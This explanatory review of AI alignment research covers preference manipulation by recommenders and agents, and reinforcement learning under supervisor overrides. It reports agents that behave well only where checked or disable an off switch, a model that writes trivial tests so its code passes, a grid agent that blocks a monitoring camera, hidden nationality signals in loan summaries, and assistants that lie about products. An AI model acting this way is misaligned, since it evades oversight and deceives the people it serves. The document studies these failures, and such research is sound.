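Two agents with the same reward can learn different behaviour because their algorithms make different assumptions about the future. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies agents whose chosen actions do not always happen, for example because a supervisor overrides them.

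Q-learning estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, it moves that estimate towards

$$R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where $R$ is the immediate reward, $\gamma$ the weight on later rewards, and $s'$ the next state. The maximum assumes that the agent will carry out the best available action next, even if a supervisor would block it. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning ends up with the best policy for a world without overrides, provided that it keeps trying every action in every state.

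"Empirical Sarsa" replaces the maximum with the value of the action actually taken. It therefore learns to account for overrides at later steps, but not for an override of the action it is currently choosing. Evolution strategies test whole policies and favour those with the highest total reward, so anything that affects the total influences which policies they select.

The researchers compared these methods on a task that an agent can do in a simulation or in reality. The agent chooses one, but 10% of the time it ends up in the other. Honest work earns 0 points in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns one point more in either place. Before the agent works in reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor stops the real task and the agent loses 3 points.

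| Method | Where it prefers to work | In the simulation | In reality | Average score these choices imply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it; the supervisor stops it | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it; the supervisor stops it | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Works honestly | Exploits the flaw | 2.7 |
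| Honest agent, for comparison | Reality | Works honestly | Works honestly | 1.8 |

For each method, all 100 training runs produced the same policy. Evolution strategies produced an agent that behaves well only where the supervisor checks. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning may be preferable despite its low score, because it makes the flaw obvious.

Ignoring interference is not always safer. In two other small tests, Q-learning left its off switch alone but drank whisky that made its later actions unreliable. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch. Designers could get the right behaviour in both tests by treating the whisky's effect as part of the environment rather than as an override.

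These tests concern changes to an agent's actions, not its target, but they still support the earlier point that a designer's choice of algorithm may produce a considering or an ignoring agent even when the objective specifies neither. They also suggest that selection by results is risky, since evolution strategies and population-based training both produced the behaviour their designers had hoped to exclude.

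### Estimating how preferences would have changed

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) came closer to a counterfactual preference objective. They trained a recommender partly on estimates of how users' preferences would have developed without it.

Their method has three steps:

1. Train a model on records of what users saw and chose, so that it infers each user's changing preferences and predicts the next choice.
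2. Run the model forward with random recommendations to estimate "natural" preference shifts.
3. Train a new recommender on simulated users, and penalise it for departing from those shifts or from users' starting preferences.

In practice, the recommender scores each chosen item three times. Let $v_t(p)$ be the value, to someone with preferences $p$, of the item that the user chooses at step $t$. The recommender maximises the total over all steps of

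$$v_t(p_t) + v_t(p_0) + v_t(q_t),$$

where $p_t$ are the user's actual preferences, $p_0$ their starting preferences, and $q_t$ the preferences they would have had with random recommendations. The first term still rewards profitable changes in preferences, while the other two make many of those changes costly.

The team tested this on simulated users whose true preferences they knew. They designed the users to be more predictable when they had certain tastes, so a recommender could gain by shifting users toward those tastes. The table shows average scores over 1,000 runs for recommenders trained directly on these users.

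| Preferences used for scoring | Short-sighted, no penalty | Long-term, no penalty | Long-term, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Starting | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender earned the highest engagement by leading users to items they would not have valued under their original tastes. The penalty prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30%. The penalised recommender had the best total, as expected, because the team trained it to maximise that total.

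In a more useful test, designers have only the learned model of users. A penalised recommender trained on that model scored 15.52 with the true users, almost as much as the 16.05 from training on them directly, so errors in the model did little damage to training.

They did more damage to evaluation. The model estimated a total of 15.15 for the penalised recommender trained on it, close to the true 15.52, but it estimated 7.17 for the unpenalised counterpart, more than twice the true 3.36. It still ranked both penalised recommenders above both unpenalised ones. A designer could use such a model to choose the safer of two very different recommenders, but should be wary of using it to decide whether one is safe enough.

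Carroll, Dragan and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences probably change in more complicated ways. Their method also assumes something about how preferences lead to choices, although its predictions held up fairly well when they made that assumption slightly wrong. Because the method uses counterfactual preferences only for scoring, the recommender can still gain by changing what users choose. The researchers warn that a system scored only on starting preferences might act to keep people from changing.

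### Limiting how far ahead an agent plans

*MONA* trains an agent on immediate rewards and an overseer's approval, which limits the agent's planning instead of changing the preferences used for scoring. The overseer judges how useful each action will be later, so the agent can still learn to work towards distant goals.

The original Bob dislikes conspiracy content, so a short-sighted agent never starts showing it to him. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, showing him this content scores 200 points more than leaving him alone, so the agent keeps doing it unless the overseer's disapproval outweighs that difference.

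*MONA* tests the method in three settings. In one, a language model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made its code look good. With MONA, it received a lower measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests. In another setting, an agent in a grid had to push one box into a hole. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block a camera so that it could push in two boxes and score twice. The MONA agent pushed in one.

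In the third setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone whether to approve the loan. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct answer perfectly. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, for example by describing the same finances more negatively, but the MONA model did not learn this.

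The result depended on where the approval came from. When the researchers computed approval from the outcome of a loan decision made by a fixed copy of the model, the model again learned to signal nationality through tone. A news site would face the same risk if it based an overseer's approval on the later clicks of simulated readers, because the program could gain by changing those readers.

Replacing a perfect overseer with a learned one may also make an agent less useful. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, revisited the grid with the box and camera. In the published results, ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of cases, while MONA with a perfect overseer led to no cheating and to the intended behaviour in 99.9%. Heath's best agent with a learned overseer never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence of safety, because an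 agent that usually fails at a task has had little chance to learn how to cheat at it. The new agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original study.

### Why good behaviour in simulation may not last

Removing an incentive from the objective does not guarantee that the trained policy will follow the intended rule. Two rules that produce the same behaviour in every training situation earn the same reward, so training may produce either.

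Suppose designers want a news program to serve the tastes readers would have had after a summer of posts that didn't influence them. In their simulator, tastes never change without the program's influence, so a program that serves whatever readers liked when they joined gets a perfect score. Then a real reader joins during the World Cup and loses interest in football by autumn, as they would have without the program's influence. The program should drop the football stories, but it has learned to serve readers' initial tastes, so it keeps showing them. It follows a different rule from the one intended, even though the objective is correct and it passed every test.

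Habits from earlier training also affect which rule a model learns. In one run of the loan experiment, the *MONA* researchers accidentally reversed part of the reward, so it encouraged the model to mention nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way still avoided mentioning nationality and hid it in the tone. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality, so it rarely tried it during training.

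Simulated users make this problem worse if they behave differently from real ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, then compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The best model scored 76.0 on a 100-point index of similarity to human behaviour and ratings, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

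The models simulating users were too cooperative. They gave all their information early, showed little real uncertainty, and, when the agent made a mistake, quietly changed course instead of objecting. They also rated conversations too favourably. More capable models were not reliably better simulators, so the gap between simulated and real users may not close as models improve. An agent trained on such simulated users would get little practice at handling people who complain or change their minds.

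*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks but worse on hard ones. Changing the model that simulated the user shifted an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The simulations were least reliable for speakers of Indian English and African American English, so a baseline built from them might misrepresent those groups most.

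Both studies used customer-service tasks in which the user's goal was fixed. Simulating how someone's goals would have developed over a year is probably harder.

### Language models trained on related objectives

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have trained a language model on a full counterfactual preference objective. The closest work concerns beliefs. Ward and colleagues (2023) applied path-specific objectives to deception in reinforcement learners and language models, and other researchers have penalised models for misleading a listener.

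In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to play a seller who wants a buyer to visit a house. A second model played the buyer, and the researchers estimated the buyer's beliefs about the house before and after the conversation. Let $\phi$ be the true facts, $b^0$ and $b^n$ the buyer's beliefs at the start and end, and $n$ the number of times the seller spoke. The penalty is

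$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\lVert \phi - b^n \rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b^0 \rVert_1\right),$$

which is the increase in the buyer's total error per message.

This measure had a correlation of 0.79 with people's ratings of deception, higher than the four alternatives the team tried. But it can miss a lie told alongside several truths. If the buyer starts 50% sure of each of five facts, their total error is 2.5. If the seller then convinces them of four truths and one lie, the error falls to 1, so the seller appears to have informed the buyer overall. Telling the truth about all five would still score better, but the seller might accept the worse score if the lie makes a visit more likely.

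| Model | Task reward | Deception score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction-trained model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Trained on conversations filtered for deception | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Trained to minimise the deception score | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The strongest method reduced deception by 77.6% but also lowered the task reward by about a quarter. Filtering the training conversations halved deception with almost no loss of reward. Abdulhai and colleagues trained for only this one task, with a simulated buyer. The method also relies on there being a true answer, such as whether a house has a garage, and no similar fact settles whether a reader should like football.

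Another approach is to delay the user's rating. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants that knew the features of three products. When simulated customers rated the conversation immediately, their satisfaction rose during training, but the real value of their purchases fell below zero, so they would have been better off buying nothing. One assistant falsely told a customer that two televisions had the 8K resolution they wanted.

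The researchers then simulated what happened after each purchase and showed customers the result before they gave a rating. The value of purchases now rose during training, and the assistant admitted that none of the televisions had 8K resolution. Raising a customer's expectations no longer improved the assistant's rating, because the rating depended on the product. A study with real users also found better outcomes and higher satisfaction.

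Delaying the rating removes the reward for creating false expectations, but not the reward for changing what people want. The experiment kept customers' preferences fixed, so it could not test this effect. If an assistant persuaded someone that they needed an expensive television, that person might still be pleased with it afterwards, and the delayed rating would then reward the persuasion.

More accurate rewards also seem to reduce unintended persuasion. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared training on an imperfect reward with training on the correct answers. The model trained on correct answers became more accurate, and it convinced people of wrong answers much less often than the model trained on the imperfect reward. For preferences, though, designers don't have the correct answers to train on.

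Newer work on long interactions mostly tests whether agents can keep up with people's changing preferences. *HorizonBench* (2026) uses life events that imply a new preference before the user mentions it, and *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) spreads signs of changing preferences through a user's history. *MultiSessionCollab* (2026) rewards agents for notes that capture every preference a user has insisted on. These skills help agents respond to real changes of mind. But rewarding an agent for serving current preferences does not discourage it from causing those changes itself, and the tests are not designed to detect such influence.

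Some recent systems use counterfactual simulations for other purposes. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a recommender on predicted reactions to items. The paper checks the simulator by changing past ratings, for example from five stars to one, and describes it as a useful substitute for real feedback but "not an oracle". Because the recommender maximises engagement, better predictions could make it better at influencing users.

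*Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) trains an assistant to predict how a user would respond to each draft of an answer. The user sees only the final draft, so a simulated user replies to the discarded ones. These replies teach the assistant to make better predictions but do not determine which preferences it should serve. To build a counterfactual preference objective from this method, designers would have to simulate the user's whole history under a baseline policy, ask what that simulated user wants, and score the assistant's actual answers against those preferences.

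## Which failures each choice of target avoids

No single target avoids every failure. The table compares five sets of preferences that designers could use to score an agent.

| Target | Agent can gain by changing preferences | False forecasts | Needs an unobservable counterfactual | Ignores welcome changes | Side effects on preferences | Target moves between decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
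| Initial preferences | When they only score outcomes | When they also predict behaviour | When they also predict behaviour | Yes | Yes | No |
| Natural shifts, baseline set once | When they only score outcomes | When they also predict behaviour | Yes | Those the agent causes | Yes | No |
| Natural shifts, baseline reset at each step | When they only score outcomes | When they also predict behaviour | Yes, over shorter periods | Only until the next reset | Yes, and they enter the target | Yes |
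| Actual preferences at each moment | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Actual preferences, influence forbidden | No | No | Yes | Prevents those the agent would cause | No | No |

In the first three rows, using the target only for scoring leaves the incentive to create panda fans. Using it for predictions as well removes that incentive but makes the forecasts wrong.

Designers also have to choose between a stable target and one that follows people's changes of mind. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) reports that, under mild assumptions, a rule for combining the preferences of successive generations must let the first generation decide for all time if the rule never reverses its own plans. A baseline set once gives a person's starting point similar priority over their later preferences.

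### Forbidding influence

The last row of the table has the fewest failures, but it rules out much of what makes an assistant useful. The agent maximises people's satisfaction at each moment, using only policies $\pi$ for which

$$P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) = P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

Each course that people's preferences $\theta$ could take over the $H$ steps of a run must be as likely as it would be if the system did nothing.

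An assistant that obeyed the constraint could not help shoppers form preferences, because they would end up with preferences they would not have formed alone. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that assistants should give this help, since first-time buyers rarely know which features will matter to them until they look at real options. In its simulation, a single action by the assistant is enough to settle a shopper's view of a feature, yet leading language models still failed to help.

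The constraint also misses some influence because it compares only probabilities. Suppose a reader would have a 50% chance of becoming a football fan without the program. The program could make the reader a fan only in the half of cases where football stories earn the most, and the probability would still be 50%.

### Eight objectives in small examples

Carroll and colleagues worked out the best policy under each of eight objectives in five small examples. These include the reluctant poet Derek, the site that loses readers' trust by using clickbait, and Bob, who starts with his original views.

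| Objective | Preferences that score each step | Bob | Derek | Clickbait site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those held at that step | Exposes him to conspiracies | Leaves him alone | News until the last step, then clickbait |
| Final reward | Those held at the end | Exposes him to conspiracies | Encourages poetry | News |
| Initial reward | Those held at the start | Leaves him alone | Encourages poetry | Clickbait |
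| Natural-shifts reward | Those he would hold without the system | Leaves him alone | Encourages poetry | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those held at that step, with influence forbidden | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |
| Myopic reward | Those held now, counting only the next step | Leaves him alone | Encourages poetry | Clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Depends on the set | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
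| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to hold | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |

Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD look best here, but both favor inaction in all three examples. (Serving news counts as inaction because Carroll and colleagues treat it as the site's default.) Inaction leaves Diana tired on the couch. The other six objectives can all lead to undesirable influence. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight either permits such influence or is too cautious.

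Final reward resembles the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings, because people judge a reply after reading it. A chatbot trained this way can get higher ratings by flattering people or hiding information from them. Privileged reward works if the designers choose the right reward, but how to choose it is the original problem.

Real-time reward can fail even when all of a person's possible preferences agree. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person initially rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0. After being influenced, they rate inaction at 25 and influence at 20. They prefer inaction in both cases, and an agent that never acts earns 50 points over ten steps. But an agent that influences the person for nine steps and then stops earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185, because the influenced person rates both options higher.

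A system trained on myopic reward may still learn to act as if it plans ahead. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose videos by their predicted effect on watch time for the whole session. Carroll and colleagues show that if a company keeps retraining such a predictor on the results of its recommendations, each round improves the policy over the session. With accurate enough predictions, the recommender ends up with the same policy as one that plans ahead.

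These examples show that each objective can fail in some setting, with made-up payoffs and preferences that the designers know perfectly. They don't show how often these objectives would fail in practice, or that every other objective must fail too. Carroll and colleagues suspect that no definitive answer exists, but they have no general impossibility theorem.

A more general theorem about real-time reward covers people whose preferences can change once and never change back, in a world without chance events. If the average score attainable after the change is higher than the best average without it, every optimal policy for a long enough run changes the person's preferences.

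### When every set of preferences must agree

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It allows a policy only if every reachable set of preferences rates the result at least as highly as inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta,$$

where $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected total score of policy $\pi$ under preferences $\theta$. A set of preferences is reachable if at least one policy gives the person some chance of holding it. Among the policies that pass, the agent must pick one that no other passing policy beats, meaning that none is at least as good under every set and better under one.

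Suppose a music app has a listener who likes pop but would come to love opera after hearing enough of it.

| Action | Rating by the pop fan | Rating by the opera lover |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the playlist alone | 5 | 5 |
| Add one aria a day | 4 | 8 |
| Play only opera | 0 | 10 |

The pop fan rates both adding an aria and playing only opera below 5, so only inaction passes. If the app moves the aria to the end of the playlist, where the pop fan enjoys it, the pop fan's rating for adding it rises from 4 to 6. Adding an aria then beats inaction under both sets of preferences, so ParetoUD chooses it, while playing only opera still fails.

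In the first version, the opera lover's gain of 3 points could not make up for the pop fan's loss of 1. ParetoUD never weighs the gain against the loss, so designers don't have to assume that the two listeners rate music on the same scale. Real-time reward requires that assumption because it adds the ratings together.

The drawback is that any reachable set of preferences can rule out an action. If the app could also make the listener hate opera, by playing one aria all day, the preferences the listener would then have could rule out the daily aria too. A more persuasive system can produce more sets of preferences, so more sets can rule out its actions, including some that people would hold only after the system manipulated them. Designers also have to know all these preferences, which is harder than estimating one counterfactual.

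ParetoUD permits some useful influence. Carroll and colleagues describe Taylor, who can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor's undecided self and both possible future selves agree that staying undecided is worst, so the system may encourage either career. But ParetoUD provides no basis for choosing between them, and an arbitrary choice could determine Taylor's working life.

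The same gap appears in the medical case. Suppose inaction means no exercise, which is worth 0 to the patient before and after hearing the test result. A plan with $k$ weeks of marathon training and $12 - k$ weeks of walks is worth $24 + 8k$ to the uninformed patient and $96 - 13k$ to the informed one. Every plan with up to seven weeks of training is better than inaction under both sets of preferences, and none of these plans beats another under both. ParetoUD would therefore accept seven weeks of dangerous running, because the informed patient still values that plan at 5. Carroll and colleagues suggest that voting methods might help choose among such policies.

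ParetoUD can also allow influence that works through fear. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a man wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than he aims for. The system can make him anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. ParetoUD selects this action, and they mark the result as hard to assess.

### Counterfactual learning with an override

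The manual override that Everitt and colleagues suggest combines two of the earlier designs. The agent plans for corrections that the user would make under the baseline policy but ignores possible changes in how it learns the reward function.

Let $L_k$ be the learning process in force at step $k$, and $\tilde D_t$ the feedback that the user would have given by step $t$ under the baseline policy. At step $k$, the agent maximises

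$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; L_k(\tilde D_t)).$$

The agent expects $\tilde D_t$ to change as the simulated user gives more feedback, but plans as if $L_k$ will stay in place. It therefore has no reason to stop the real user from using the override to switch to the current reward function.

In the medical case, an assistant whose simulated baseline is doing nothing arranges four weeks of training and eight weeks of walks, worth a total of 44 points to the informed patient. If the patient uses the override after one week of training, the other 11 weeks become walks, and the total rises to −5 + 11 × 8 = 83. But the assistant has no reason to keep its bookings flexible in case of an override, so it may already have committed the patient to all four weeks of training.

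The override helps only after somebody notices a problem. From then on, the agent follows current preferences, so its target changes from one decision to the next and reflects any earlier manipulation. Everitt and colleagues leave side effects and the problem of specifying a good reward function for future work.

### Asking people which influence they accept

People can also have preferences about being influenced. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't represent these directly, because people in it rate events but not changes in their own preferences. If they could rate such changes, Diana might accept nudges and Bob might refuse conspiracy content, even though their other ratings are identical.

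*Constructive Alignment* comes close to this idea, though it proposes general limits instead of asking each user. An agent would maximise its estimate of a person's well-being under five constraints:

- it must not increase conflict between the person's immediate wants, goals and deeper values beyond a set limit;
- the person, looking back at the end, must broadly endorse what happened;
- their preferences must stay within a set distance of a baseline;
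- their factual beliefs must not become less accurate;
- when unsure what they want, the agent should keep their future options open.

Together, these constraints can separate cases that ParetoUD cannot. Bob the conspiracy theorist would endorse what happened to him, but his beliefs have become less accurate, so the policy fails the accuracy test. An energetic Diana would endorse the nudges, and they need not mislead her. The accuracy test is less useful for changes that don't involve facts, such as a new taste for football.

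The limit on influence still requires a counterfactual. For each step $t$, it measures the distance between average preferences under the agent's policy $\pi$ and under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta_t = d\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \sum_t \Delta_t \leq B, \qquad \Delta_t \leq \delta_{\max}.$$

In the paper, $\delta_{\max}$ is meant to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits the distance from the baseline. With a limit of 0.05, a program may move a reader's preference for politics from 0.50 to 0.55 in one step, but may not move it by 0.03 in each of two steps. The formula also compares only averages. A program that moves the reader to either 0.20 or 0.80, with equal probability, has a measured influence of zero.

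A strict limit could also block welcome changes, such as the patient's switch from marathon training to walks, which is large and sudden but comes from accurate information. *Constructive Alignment* leaves the baseline and the limits open, and suggests comparing an educational system with a human tutor instead of with inaction. Letting users choose these settings would bring the proposal closer to explicit consent.

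*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) scores chatbots with simpler rules that need no counterfactual. A reply loses 5 points for directly pressing users to change or abandon a stated value, and 3 for subtle steering, such as counterarguments they didn't ask for. Under a separate rule, it loses 7 for ignoring a factual error. The assistant can therefore correct a patient's mistake about a test result, but should argue against the patient's values only on request. However, checking replies one at a time could miss a slow drift in which each reply looks harmless.

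*Who's in Charge?* (2026) applies a broader standard to real conversations, looking for cases where an AI changes users' moral judgements in ways that don't reflect their "authentic values". This standard would allow welcome changes, but somebody has to decide which values are authentic, which is much like deciding which preferences to use as the target.

Users can also limit a recommender's influence themselves. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who sometimes ignore recommendations to keep their preferences from changing too much. The designers don't have to estimate a counterfactual, but users have to notice the drift and consume less content. The platform earns more from users who don't resist, so it still has an incentive to influence them.

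Asking for consent can influence the answer. In experiments reported in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), training people or rewording a question changed the preferences they expressed. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) raises the possibility that a system could change users' views of what counts as manipulation. It also leaves open whether people can legitimately choose a health assistant that manipulates them for their own good.

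The timing of consent matters for the same reason as the timing of a baseline. Asking only once would hold Alice to her first answer even after she has genuinely reconsidered, while asking before every decision would let Bob, who has already been influenced, consent to further influence.
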